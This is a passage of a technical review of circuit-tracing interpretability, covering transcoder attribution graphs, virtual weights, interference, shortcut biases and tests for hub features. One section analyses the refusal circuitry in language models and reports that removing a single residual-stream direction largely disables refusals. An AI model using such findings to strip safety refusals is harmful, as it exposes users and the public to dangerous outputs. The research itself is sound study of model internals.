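*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) describes an even clearer case, the head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions. The head plays a similar role when the model classifies the sentiment of a text or follows a dialogue between two speakers. In each case, it attends to content that the model has marked as relevant and copies it. But the sets of features that direct it are disjoint across these tasks (a Jaccard index of 0), and the features point in nearly unrelated directions in the residual stream. The head can treat them alike because its weights map them close together.

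Luger and colleagues looked at only a handful of examples and are not certain that the head has a single function. A recurring head is also weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it may seem, because one head can have unrelated functions. Another head they studied links the two parts of a year such as 1776, joins the pieces of long words, and attends from one new line to an earlier one. It could appear in graphs for a history question and a piece of formatted text without doing the same thing in both.

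Besides counting features, it is therefore worth counting attention heads and the features that direct each one. Nobody has done this over a large set of prompts. A natural first step would be to check how often the "correct answer" features direct attention in questions on different subjects.

### Other ways to bring attention into the graph

Several groups have developed alternatives to freezing attention. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes graphs of Qwen3-1.7B from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, in which attention has its own nodes. Selecting one lists the feature pairs that made it attend to a token. This should make it easier to search many graphs for features that direct attention, but anyone counting connections would have to decide how to combine these pairs with ordinary edges.

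*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the space in which an attention head compares queries and keys into a few interpretable parts. Because these parts come from a different method, they could be used to check results from transcoder or autoencoder features.

Further training can also simplify the model's attention. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* trains GPT-2 to use fewer attention connections. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", a set of edges in the CLT graph involved five heads, compared with more than forty in the ordinary model. Across ten graphs, the sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer token pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of the attention-mediated effects. Having so few heads makes it more practical to work out why each one attends where it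 does. But the extra training may change which features recur, so the results describe the sparse model and not necessarily the original.

### Features that are switched off

A transcoder graph normally contains only active features, so it can omit features that matter because something has suppressed them. For example, explaining why Haiku names a sport for Michael Jordan requires explaining why its default "can't answer" features are weak or inactive, but the graph has no nodes for the inactive ones.

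The most effective inhibitors could look poorly connected in hub counts, because a feature that is completely suppressed doesn't appear in the graph. Suppose "Assistant" features add 6 to the pre-activation of a "can't answer" feature, and a "known answer" feature subtracts 4. If the threshold is between 0 and 2, the "can't answer" feature is active, and the graph shows an edge of −4 into it. If the "known answer" feature subtracts 7 instead, the total is −1, so the "can't answer" feature is off and both its node and the edge disappear. A feature that completely suppressed 50 others would have no edges to any of them.

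Recurrence counts can also miss a shared mechanism. The "can't answer" group may be prominent in the graph for an unknown name and largely absent from the graph for a famous one, even though the same default operates on both prompts.

Researchers can add an inactive feature to a graph if they already suspect that it matters. Its incoming edges are easy to calculate because they depend on the activations of the sources, not its own. But its outgoing edges are all zero, so its influence is zero and normal pruning would remove it. Researchers have to work out separately what the feature would have done if active.

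Finding the right features is harder, since all but a few hundred of the 30 million features in Haiku's largest CLT are inactive on a typical token. Ameisen and colleagues found the "can't answer" features by comparing pairs of prompts with known and unknown names, and keeping features that were active on at least one prompt in each pair. They also suggest removing active features one at a time and recording which inactive features become active. With 235 active features per token, a 20-token prompt would need about 4,700 tests. Even then, a feature suppressed by two others might stay inactive when only one is removed.

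## Do prompt-independent weights show hubs more reliably?

An attribution graph records one run of the model. *The Circuits Research Landscape*, the review published on Neuronpedia, calls such graphs "execution traces". A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. For a wider view, researchers can merge the graphs for many prompts or read the connections between features from the transcoder's weights, which are the same for every prompt.

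### Merging graphs

The simplest way to merge graphs is to keep one node per feature and every edge that occurs in any graph. But this gives higher degrees to features that appear in many graphs. If a feature has ten outgoing edges each time it appears, five always the same and five new, it has 5 + 20 × 5 = 105 edges after 20 graphs. A feature with the same pattern that appears in only two graphs has 15. Degrees in a merged graph are comparable only between features that appear in similar numbers of graphs.

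An edge's average weight depends on whether graphs that lack the edge are counted. If an edge has a weight of 4 in five graphs out of 100 and is absent from the rest, its average is 0.2 over all the graphs and 4 over those that contain it. The first average measures how much the connection matters across the whole set of prompts, and the second measures how strong it is when it appears.

Merging can also combine inputs that never work together. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) sampled 100 activations of a feature and listed the earlier features and attention heads that contributed most to each one. They grouped the texts whose lists overlapped. In Gemma-2-2B, features in the first layer averaged 1.05 groups, those in layer 7 averaged 4.5, and those in layers 12 and 21 averaged just under 3. A merged graph would give a typical layer-7 feature the inputs of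 all its groups, so the feature could appear to combine a lot of information when it really has several alternative triggers or unrelated meanings.

### The weight between two features

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda showed in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) that a connection between transcoder features splits into a part that depends on the input and a part that does not. The fixed part is called a virtual weight. For two CLT features, Ameisen and colleagues define it as

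V(s→t) = ( Σ d_s(ℓ) ) · e_t, summed over the layers ℓ = ℓ_s, …, ℓ_t − 1

where d_s(ℓ) is the decoder vector with which the source s writes to layer ℓ, and e_t is the target's encoder vector. Only the layers before the target count, because the target cannot read anything written later.

Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, the source is in layer 3 and the target is in layer 5. If the source writes (1, 0) to layer 3 and (1, 1) to layer 4, the sum is (2, 1). If the target's encoder vector is (0.5, 1), the virtual weight is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 2. On any token where the source's activation is 3, it adds 6 to the target's pre-activation through the residual stream.

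An edge in an attribution graph also includes any effect that attention carries from the source feature to the target feature. If the two features are on different tokens, attention carries the entire effect. Virtual weights therefore leave out every edge between tokens, such as those from the features on "Dallas" to those on the last token of the prompt.

### Interference

Every feature has a nonzero virtual weight to nearly every feature in later layers. The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than the transcoder has features, so the features' directions can't all be at right angles. In two dimensions, for example, three vectors of length 1 can be at best 120 degrees apart, and the dot product of any two is then −0.5. If these vectors represented three unrelated concepts, each would still affect the other two. Researchers call such unwanted connections interference weights.

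In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied these weights in small networks where the intended connections are known. They trained a network to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions, then retrained it from a different random start. The real weights were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights in the two networks were unrelated. In a more complicated network, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, real and interference weights overlapped in size, so no cutoff could separate them. Olah and colleagues describe these results as very preliminary.

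For example, one feature in 18L, Anthropic's small research model, promotes the names of games, but many of the features with the largest virtual weights to or from it have no clear link to games. Ranking features by their number of large virtual weights would count these connections too.

Ameisen and colleagues took 1,000 features from their pruned addition graphs, spread evenly over the layers of 18L, and computed all the virtual weights into and out of them. They then checked which pairs of features were ever active together in about 150 million tokens of training data. Even among positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together, so the source feature could not have activated its target in that data.

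The researchers acknowledge that some of these connections may still be used on rarer text. In their largest CLT for 18L, 88 of 10 million features are active per token, so an average feature would fire about 1,300 times in 150 million tokens. A connection used in only one of every 10,000 firings would probably not show up.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) measured whether individual weights help or harm a trained model. Their one-layer transformer has 2.9 million parameters, which expand into 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs. To spell "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model must follow "IN" with "E". The largest direct weight from "IN" to an output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make predictions worse.

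A weight's effectiveness is how much it changes the output probabilities, for better or worse, and its helpfulness is how much the model's loss rises without it. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size, but the great majority of the most effective weights were helpful. Removing the least effective 70% of weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats from its starting value of 3.38.

This makes effectiveness a better basis for finding hubs than raw size, but it doesn't produce a sparse network. If the remaining 30% of weights were spread evenly, each feature would still connect to about 1,200 of the 4,096 possible output tokens. For the weights from "IN", effectiveness also ranged over ten orders of magnitude with no gap separating the weights that matter from the rest, so any count of connections would depend on the cutoff.

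### Correcting for co-activation

Measuring every weight's effect on the loss is too expensive for a large model. Ameisen and colleagues instead multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how active the source is when the target is active. They call the result target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

TWERA(i→j) = E[a_i · a_j] / E[a_j] × V(i→j)

Here a_i and a_j are the activations of the source and the target, and E is the average over many tokens. If the two features are never active together, TWERA is 0, no matter how large V is. For the game feature in 18L, ranking connections by TWERA removed many of the unrelated concepts and kept the sensible ones, such as a feature for ultimate frisbee.

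But the correction can also create hubs. If the source fires independently of the target, the fraction in the formula equals E[a_i], the source's average activation. A feature that is active very often then gets a large multiplier for every target. The following invented example compares a frequent feature P with a specific feature Q. Both connect to a target T and have equally small virtual weights to 1,000 other features that fire independently of them.

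| | P (frequent) | Q (specific) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens on which it is active | 50% | 0.1% |
| Activation when active | 4 | 4 |
| Virtual weight to T | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Average activation, weighted by T's activation | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| TWERA to T | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Virtual weight to each of the 1,000 others | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| TWERA to each of the 1,000 others | 0.10 | 0.0002 |

Q has a stronger virtual weight to T than P does. Q fires on only one token in 1,000, but it is active on a tenth of the tokens where T fires. P still has the higher TWERA, and with a cutoff of 0.05, P has 1,001 outgoing connections while Q has one. This difference comes entirely from how often the two features fire. Firing frequency also distorts co-activation networks.

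P does add a little to many targets. But a feature that is active on half of all tokens works partly like a constant, so its high degree is weak evidence of how the model's features are connected. A search for hubs should therefore compare features with similar average activations, and report V and the co-activation term separately.

This seems to matter in real transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues found that many extremely small virtual weights had a strong TWERA, so the co-activation term determined which connections looked important. Golimblevskaia and colleagues point out that the results therefore depend on the dataset. Features for the Human/Assistant format would look much better connected in a dataset of conversations than in one of books. Turner and colleagues' effectiveness score doesn't remove the problem, because it is also an average over all tokens, and they found that it gave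 similar results to a measure closely related to TWERA.

TWERA also handles inhibition poorly. If a feature always switches its target off, the two are never active together, so the TWERA between them is 0. Filtering by co-activation would discard this connection along with the interference. A large negative weight between two features that never fire together could therefore be either inhibition or interference.

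TWERA also ignores attention, which can reverse the meaning of a direct weight. One feature in Turner and colleagues' model fires on new lines in blocks of code. Its largest positive direct weights come from the token's position, but position information arriving through attention almost exactly cancels this direct input. The direct weights alone would therefore wrongly suggest that position is the feature's main input. The feature relies on attention to detect the code, and negative direct weights from other whitespace tokens keep it from firing on them.

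### Other ways to choose the connections

Golimblevskaia and colleagues keep a connection only if its virtual weight is more than three standard deviations from the average for that target and layer. They use the remaining connections to describe features by the tokens that activate them, then run the model to check that those tokens do activate them. Only 25% of features in Llama-3.2-1B, 33% in Gemma-2-2B and 59% in GPT-2 got a description that passed this check.

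The outlier rule would not be enough to count connections. If the weights from a layer of 16,384 features followed a normal distribution, about 22 would be more than three standard deviations above the average by chance. A feature could therefore appear to have dozens of incoming connections that are all noise. But a feature with hundreds of equally strong real inputs might have no outliers, because those inputs would raise the standard deviation.

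*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) learns which weights to keep. In a rebuilt 128-feature version of the toy network, its best variant ranked even the interference weights by how helpful they were, and a pruned network reached a lower loss than the full one. A different method was best at recovering the weights known to be important, so ranking weights well by loss doesn't guarantee finding the right connections. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that methods that break a model's parameters into components haven't been tested on a network with a known amount of interference.

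The most direct solution is to train the transcoder to have few connections. *Sparsely-Connected Cross-Layer Transcoders* (Drori, 2025) gives every virtual weight a switch that training can turn off, and penalizes each switch left on. Whether two features are connected is then fixed after training, so a feature's degree doesn't depend on a cutoff chosen later. Negative weights can remain, and features trained on attention outputs capture part of what attention does, although the attention patterns still come from the original model.

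Drori tried this on Pythia-70m, a six-layer model, and examined features from a version with a median of about 100 connections per feature. Many features and connections made sense, but the reconstruction was poor and many features never fired. Feature splitting also inflated the connection counts. A feature that depends on whether the text is about an animal might have separate inputs for elephants, lizards, cats and so on, instead of a single "animal" input. A high in-degree could therefore simply mean that the transcoder had split the input concept finely.

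### Addition

Global weights have been easiest to read for addition. Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features active on at least ten of them. This left 2,931 features in 18L, which form at most about 4.3 million pairs, compared with about 50 trillion in a CLT with 10 million features. Most of the virtual weights between these features made sense, even without a correction for co-activation.

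The weights showed a more general version of the graph for 36 + 59. Features that detect one of the two numbers feed "lookup table" features for particular combinations, such as 6 + 9, and these feed features for properties of the sum. For example, a feature for sums ending in 5 gets input from the lookup features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8.

The lookup step is necessary because a feature's pre-activation is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers. Call it f(x, y) = u(x) + v(y). Then

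f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

If a feature fires on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both terms on the left are above its threshold, so at least one term on the right must be too. The feature would then also fire on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so it could not be a detector for sums of 5. The model needs intermediate features for particular combinations before it can merge them.

Some convergence is therefore expected from the arithmetic. Five pairs of digits add up to a number ending in 5 (0 and 5, 1 and 4, 2 and 3, 6 and 9, 7 and 8). If one lookup feature handled each pair in either order, a feature for sums ending in 5 would have five such inputs, which would be no reason to call it a hub. Fifty such inputs would be surprising, unless the transcoder had split the lookup features.

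### The refusal funnel

The most clearly defined hub hypothesis in this literature concerns refusals. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for specific dangers feed general "harmful request" features. Anthropic's researchers also traced this pattern in the global weights, following a general feature's TWERA weights backwards to features for many kinds of harm and forwards to refusal features deeper in the model. If features for many kinds of harm feed a few general features, which then trigger the refusal, those few features are a hub with a clear function.

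If the hypothesis is right, removing the features for one kind of harm should mainly affect refusals of that kind, while removing the general features should affect refusals of every kind. The general features should also have more inputs from features for different harms than do other features in the same layers that fire equally often.

It is unclear how many features share the role of hub. In Haiku, the hub looks more like a well-connected region than one central node. The several dozen features that were consistently influential across 200 harmful prompts also had strong global connections to one another. Their decoder vectors formed several loose groups, which suggests that the model does more than make a single yes-or-no decision.

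*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found a smaller core of sparse-autoencoder features that mattered for refusing every kind of harm tested, seven in a Gemma model and ten in a Llama model. In Llama, suppressing only the features specific to one kind of harm did little to stop refusals, and the paper suggests that these features act indirectly, as triggers further upstream. This fits the funnel, but the counts depend on how many kinds of harm the test includes.

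*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) finds a bottleneck at a single direction in the residual stream, rather than at a feature, at layer 15 of a model. The model normally refused 93.8% of 64 harmful prompts, and removing the direction at all layers reduced this to 6.3%. Disabling the 3,000 most important of about 261,000 connections reduced the refusal rate to 20.3%. Then restoring only the value along the layer-15 direction recovered about 94% of the lost tendency to refuse, as measured at the end of the prompt.

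Many features can still write to a single direction, and many can read from it. The result shows that information about refusal can pass through one number per token, but not that one feature computes that number. The paper warns against concluding that all natural refusal is one-dimensional.

The funnel may also have two separate stages. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) finds that a multilingual model detects harm in its middle layers, in nearly the same direction for English and several Indian languages. The change that produces the refusal grows much larger in later layers and is nearly orthogonal to the harm direction (a cosine of at most 0.10). Adding the harm direction at layer 10 did not lead to a refusal. The features that gather evidence of harm may therefore be different from the ones that cause the refusal, and a search for one node with many inputs and many outputs could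 miss both.

TWERA measures the funnel's width poorly because it averages over every occasion when the target is active. Suppose a general "harmful request" feature has 20 inputs, each for a different kind of harm and active on a twentieth of harmful requests. If every input has an activation of 10 when active and a virtual weight of 0.5, each has a TWERA of 10 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.25. The general feature is active on every refusal, so with the same activation and weight, its connection to a refusal feature has a TWERA of 5. A cutoff of 1 would remove all 20 input connections and keep the output connection, even though on a prompt about any one of those harms, the matching input connection would be as strong as the output connection.

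A better test would restrict which features are compared, as worked for addition. One could run a large, balanced set of requests covering many kinds of harm, along with harmless requests in the same format, and keep the features active on at least a few of the harmful ones. Raw virtual weights among these features would show which general features have inputs from the most kinds of harm, compared with features that fire at similar rates. Much of the funnel must run through attention, because the dangerous words and the start of the reply are on different tokens. Merging the attribution graphs for the same prompts, with each kind of harm weighted equally, would add the connections through attention.

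## Could the transcoder create the pattern, and how can that be tested?

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can give a single feature the connections of several separate steps in the original model. It can also leave out a step in that model where many inputs meet. Either would change which nodes look like hubs and which features recur.

### How one feature collects many edges

Features in per-layer transcoders (PLTs) and cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) can both affect every later layer, because the residual stream carries forward whatever they write. But a PLT feature writes only one vector, so it can strongly affect only targets that are sensitive to that direction. A CLT feature writes a separate vector for each layer it outputs to, and these vectors can point in different directions.

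Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, and two targets in layer 5 have encoder vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). A PLT feature that writes (1, 0) at layer 3 has a virtual weight of 1 to the first target and 0 to the second. A CLT feature that writes (1, 0) at layer 3 and (0, 1) at layer 4 has a weight of 1 to both. With a PLT, the second connection would have to come from another feature, perhaps one in layer 4 that the first feature activates.

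Ameisen and colleagues found that some CLT features write mainly to one or a few layers, while others write strongly all the way to the last layer. Most fall in between. A search for hubs should therefore compare features that write to similar numbers of layers.

This design also shortens paths. One measure of path length is the average number of steps from the prompt's tokens to the output, with each path weighted by its strength. In the toy Dallas graph, two-step paths have a total strength of 0.30 and three-step paths 0.34, so the average is (2 × 0.30 + 3 × 0.34) / 0.64 ≈ 2.5 steps. For an analogy about capital cities, Ameisen and colleagues report an average of 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with PLTs that have the same total number of features.

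### Copenhagen and Denmark

For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the extra steps in the PLT graph come from a seven-step path of only "Copenhagen" features, each activating the next. In the CLT graph, features in layer 1 replace the whole path.

Models probably repeat a concept like this because the residual stream tends to grow from layer to layer, so after normalisation anything written early has less effect unless later layers write it again. Merging the repeats makes the graph easier to read. It also makes tracing more reliable, since a PLT that lacks one "Copenhagen" feature would break the chain.

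But the PLT graph also shows "Copenhagen" features activating a "Denmark" feature, after which the two concepts reinforce each other over several layers. The CLT graph shows none of this. If the original model works this way too, the CLT has removed an interaction between two concepts as well as the repetition of a single concept.

CLTs still give better replacement scores. For the prompt from a patent text, the CLT graph scored 0.61 and the PLT graph 0.37, although their completeness scores were almost the same (0.80 and 0.78). Path length could explain most of the gap, because losses build up with each step. Raising each completeness score to the power of the path length gives 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 for the CLT and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40 for the PLTs. This calculation is rough because the path lengths come from a different prompt, but it shows that skipping a real step could raise a CLT's replacement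 score, so a higher score is not evidence that the CLT has the steps right.

In *The Circuits Research Landscape*, Lindsey and colleagues also found that CLTs did better than PLTs, though not dramatically, even with the same number of parameters. They list as an open question what the cross-layer connections correspond to in the original model.

### Does the sparsity penalty reward shortcuts?

In 2026, a group of interpretability researchers argued that CLT training encourages features to skip intermediate steps. They argued this because the sparsity penalty depends on the length of a feature's concatenated decoder vectors. Concatenating nine vectors of length 1 gives a vector of length √9 = 3 rather than 9, so one feature that writes to nine layers incurs a much smaller penalty than nine features that each write to one layer.

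The tanh function widens the gap. The table assumes that every decoder vector has length 1 and that c times the activation is also 1. The last column shows what would happen if the penalty added up the lengths of the nine vectors instead of joining the vectors and taking a single length.

| Features used | Penalty with joined vectors | Penalty with summed lengths |
|---|---|---|
| One feature writing to one layer | 0.76 | 0.76 |
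| One feature writing to nine layers | 0.995 | 1.00 |
| Nine features writing to one layer each | 6.85 | 6.85 |

Once a feature is active, writing to eight more layers adds about 0.23 to the penalty, while eight new features would add 6.1. If an early feature can predict a later MLP's output, training therefore strongly pushes the CLT to use that feature to reconstruct the output, whether or not the model computes something in between.

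To check this, the researchers built a small network whose steps they knew. It has four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either 1 or −1, and it computes whether both a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer has four neurons. One computes ReLU(a − b − 1), where ReLU turns negative numbers into 0, so it outputs 1 only if a is 1 and b is −1. The other three cover the remaining ways a pair can differ. A single neuron in the second layer adds the four outputs and subtracts 1, so it is active only if both pairs differ.

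The CLT reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs without using any second-layer features. Eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table. Four each detected one of the input combinations for which the answer is yes, and the other four detected matching pairs. Together they wrote the final answer directly to the second layer. A PLT trained on the same network had a second-layer feature that read the first layer's results, as the real neuron does.

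The second-layer neuron is the most hub-like node in this network, because it has four inputs and the answer depends on it entirely. But counting connections in the CLT graph would not reveal it.

Other researchers questioned how much this matters. One suggested testing the CLT on inputs other than 1 and −1. For example, with a = 3 and the other inputs at −1, the real network outputs 2, even though c and d are the same. A lookup table fitted to the 16 ordinary inputs would not necessarily give the same output. To this critic, unfaithful steps mattered only if they caused wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. The original researchers replied that two models can multiply any pair of numbers correctly and still use different methods. Research on hubs counts the steps themselves, so the steps matter even if the predictions are right.

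Another objection was that the CLT's solution is reasonable because a single layer could compute the same function. The solution is valid, but the actual network computes the answer in two steps.

### Signs of shortcuts in language models

The evidence from language models is less direct because no one knows their true circuits in the same detail. The researchers trained a CLT and PLTs with 10,000 features per layer on GPT-2 small. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the PLTs had similar numbers across layers. One would expect this difference if early CLT features did some of the computation of later layers.

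Not all CLTs follow this pattern. Lindsey and colleagues report that in their training runs, the number of active features per layer generally increased with depth, then dropped sharply in the last few layers. The concentration in the first layer may therefore depend on the training method.

The researchers also compared PLT and CLT graphs of Gemma-2-2B on several dozen prompts by adding up the positive edges into the most likely output. In the PLT graphs, the total grew steadily with each layer. In the CLT graphs, nearly all of it came from the first two layers. The CLT and the PLTs came from different groups, so other differences in training could have contributed to this result.

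In one case, the two kinds of transcoder led to different explanations for the same behaviour. The MIT software licence contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell", and Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell" with near certainty. In the PLT graph, one group of features promotes forms of "sell" and another promotes present-tense verbs. The verb features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of such verbs and on none of 20 control prompts. Applying negative steering to the verb features changed the model's prediction from "sell" to "selling", and a similar intervention worked on a licence the researchers had made up.

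The CLT graph had no equivalent of the verb features. Its "sell" features got their input mainly from features in the first two layers that either identified single tokens or were always active. The PLT graph suggests that the model combines general grammar with some memorisation, while the CLT graph suggests that it has simply memorised the text. The steering results favour the PLT version, but memorisation alone might still be enough to produce "sell".

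The two graphs would also lead to different lists of recurring features. A study based on PLTs might find the verb features in many graphs of unrelated texts, while one based on CLTs would miss them and find the always-active early features.

A possible remedy is to add up the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors separately, so that writing to nine layers makes the penalty nine times as large before the tanh. One person who had tried this on Qwen-3 models saw little change in how active features were spread across the layers. This may be because the tanh had already levelled off, in which case the nine-layer feature's penalty in the table would rise only from 0.995 to 1.00. Letting each feature write only to the next five layers or so would limit shortcuts more directly, but it would split long chains such as "Copenhagen" into several features.

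### One structure, many features

A transcoder can also hide a shared mechanism by breaking it into pieces. Lindsey and colleagues warn that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure, because training rewards them for preserving information but not the arrangement of the model's representations.

Their example is addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that language models place numbers along a helix, a spiral on which one direction tracks a number's size and circular directions track properties such as its last digit. A model could then add two numbers by combining their angles, as one adds hours on a clock. Attribution graphs of the same task contain lookup features for particular combinations of digits.

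If the helix is the better description, the model uses the same few directions for every sum. But a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 would be active on only 2% of sums of two random numbers. A recurrence count would therefore show many rare features where the model has one common mechanism. This is more than feature splitting, because grouping the features would not restore their positions on the helix.

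The helix may also be an incomplete account. Ameisen and colleagues found important features for numbers that begin with particular digits, such as 95, which periodic functions can't describe well. They also suspect that some of their less important features are artefacts of the periodic structure.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* compares CLT features with a circuit that other researchers had already worked out from neurons. Given a prompt such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 11. In the neuron circuit, several neurons each promote later years and suppress earlier ones for a wide range of starting years.

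Goodfire's CLT had about 590,000 features. The researchers built a graph for the 1711 prompt, selected the features with the strongest edges to the ten most likely outputs, and tested them with starting years across the century. Many made sense, but they were less tidy than the neurons:

- One of the most influential features promoted years above about 60, largely regardless of the starting year.
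- Another contributed only for starting years from 06 to 14, and a third only for 11.
- One promoted even numbers after odd starting years. It also fired on "and" in "pros and cons", so it may represent opposites more generally.

The feature for years 06 to 14 could appear in at most about 9% of the graphs for this task, whereas the neurons work across most of the range. Goodfire expects many similar features for other starting years. However, selecting features from one prompt favours those that suit 1711, and Goodfire notes that combining many prompts might give a cleaner circuit. The test also measured each feature's direct effect separately, so it may not capture how the features work together.

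### What interventions can confirm

Intervening in the original model can help separate its mechanisms from the transcoder's, but some interventions are almost certain to produce results that agree with the graph.

To suppress a CLT feature, Ameisen and colleagues calculate how the MLP outputs in a chosen range of layers would change without it, then run the model with those outputs held at the new values. Simply subtracting the feature's vectors at every layer could count its effect twice, because a later MLP's output may already depend on an earlier one's. MLPs after the chosen range run as usual.

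If the graph has an edge from feature A to feature B, and the intervention's range of layers extends to B's layer, suppressing A is almost certain to change B, because researchers have altered exactly the inputs that the edge represents. They learn more by testing whether the effect then continues as predicted, from B to a third feature C and on to the output.

An intervention can confirm an edge of a CLT hub for the wrong reason, and this happens most easily when the edge is long. Suppose a feature in layer 2 has an edge to one in layer 15. An intervention covering all the layers between them would confirm the edge even if the model computes the second feature from the first through several steps that the CLT has skipped.

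A stricter test would suppress the feature only in layers 2 and 3, once with the later MLPs free to change and once with them held at their original outputs. If the layer-15 feature weakens much more when the MLPs are free to change, the effect depends on steps in between. Those steps might only repeat the same concept, as in the "Copenhagen" chain, or they might compute something new.

The rank correlation of 0.72 between influence and the effect of removing a feature comes from a more general test. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed each feature in its own layer and the next two, then measured the changes in later features. The correlation is good evidence that influence predicts which features affect each other. But some of the feature pairs had direct edges, which probably raised the correlation, and the comparison ignored the sign of each effect.

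They also made the same change in the local replacement model and the original model and compared the results. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. Both measures got worse over further layers. Larger transcoders were slightly less accurate about the direction of these changes and much less accurate about their size.

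PLTs were about as accurate as CLTs in direction. PLTs had lower squared error after one layer, but the error grew slightly faster in the largest PLTs. These tests therefore don't settle which kind of transcoder is more faithful, but they show that claims about effects many layers away are less reliable. This is a particular problem for early features with many long edges.

Published case studies also tend to give more favourable results than a blind test would. Ameisen and colleagues usually tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect, and they often had to push features to negative values to change the output. These choices are reasonable for showing that a mechanism exists, but a comparison between a supposed hub and other features needs to use the same layer range and intervention strength for all of them.

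### Testing a proposed hub

Suppose a CLT feature has more edges than expected for its layer and position. Gemma-2-2B would be a convenient model for testing it, because both CLTs and PLTs are openly available. The test could work like this:

1. Choose new prompts on which the feature is active, including some from other tasks. Reusing the prompts that made it look like a hub would favour it.
2. Pick about 50 control features from the same layer that fire equally often, have similar activations and write to a similar number of layers.
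3. Set the feature to zero in a short range of layers fixed beforehand, and do the same for each control.
4. Count how many of the original model's neurons change by more than a set amount after that range. Counting neurons gives every transcoder the same yardstick, whereas the number of affected features would depend on the size of the dictionary.
5. Repeat the test with attention patterns free to change.
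6. Repeat it with a second CLT trained from a different random start, with a PLT and with neurons.

If the feature were no different from its 50 controls, it would have about a 2% chance of affecting more neurons than all of them. The result is more convincing if it holds on most prompts. Swapping features between prompts, as Birardi and Paulo did, can show that a feature plays the same role in different prompts, but it doesn't measure how many units the feature affects.

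Training the second CLT is feasible. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma's 2-billion-parameter model takes about 210 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. They estimate about 3,800 hours for a CLT with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter model.

Finding the same feature in another transcoder is harder. One could look for features that fire on the same tokens and write in similar directions, but a second CLT may divide the concept differently, and a PLT may have a chain of features for it. In that case, one should remove the whole chain at once and compare the effect with that of removing other chains of the same length.

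| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The feature affects no more neurons than the controls | Its edges came from high activation, pruning or chance |
| It affects far more, and the PLT has a chain of features for the same concept | The concept has wide effects, but the CLT has gathered the edges of several nodes into one |
| It affects far more, but only through PLT features for other concepts | The CLT has skipped steps, and one of them may be the real hub |
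| It affects far more, and so does a matching PLT feature or small group of neurons | The hub probably belongs to the model |

Comparing only the overall shapes of CLT and PLT graphs, as Kenney did, would not be enough to distinguish these cases.

### Neurons as a check

Neurons are the best check on a transcoder because they are part of the original model. A neuron writes one fixed vector at one layer, so it can't absorb a chain of later neurons. Several studies in 2026 have challenged the main objection to using neurons, which was that they seemed impossible to interpret.

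In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons can give as sparse a description of a model's computation as sparse-autoencoder features do, and built a method for tracing circuits through the neurons. Researchers can therefore repeat a hub test without training another network.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what makes neurons fire and what they contribute to the output. In about 1% or fewer of sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, for example, promotes "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron makes the same contribution each time, although its triggers suggest two unrelated functions. It would be a recurring output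 unit in graphs for both prompts.

Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. One could therefore look for a chain like "Copenhagen" by finding neurons in successive layers that write similar vectors. If a CLT feature's edges match the combined edges of such a chain, the CLT has probably merged repeated steps. If the neurons in between write quite different vectors, the CLT may have skipped a real step.

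In their experiments on facts, making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represented related concepts. Removing a single neuron may therefore have little effect even if the concept it represents is a hub, so the hub test should also remove groups of related neurons and compare the effect with that of removing random groups of the same size.

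Neurons are practical units for such interventions. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that adding neurons' output vectors steered models about as well as adding vectors from trained methods.

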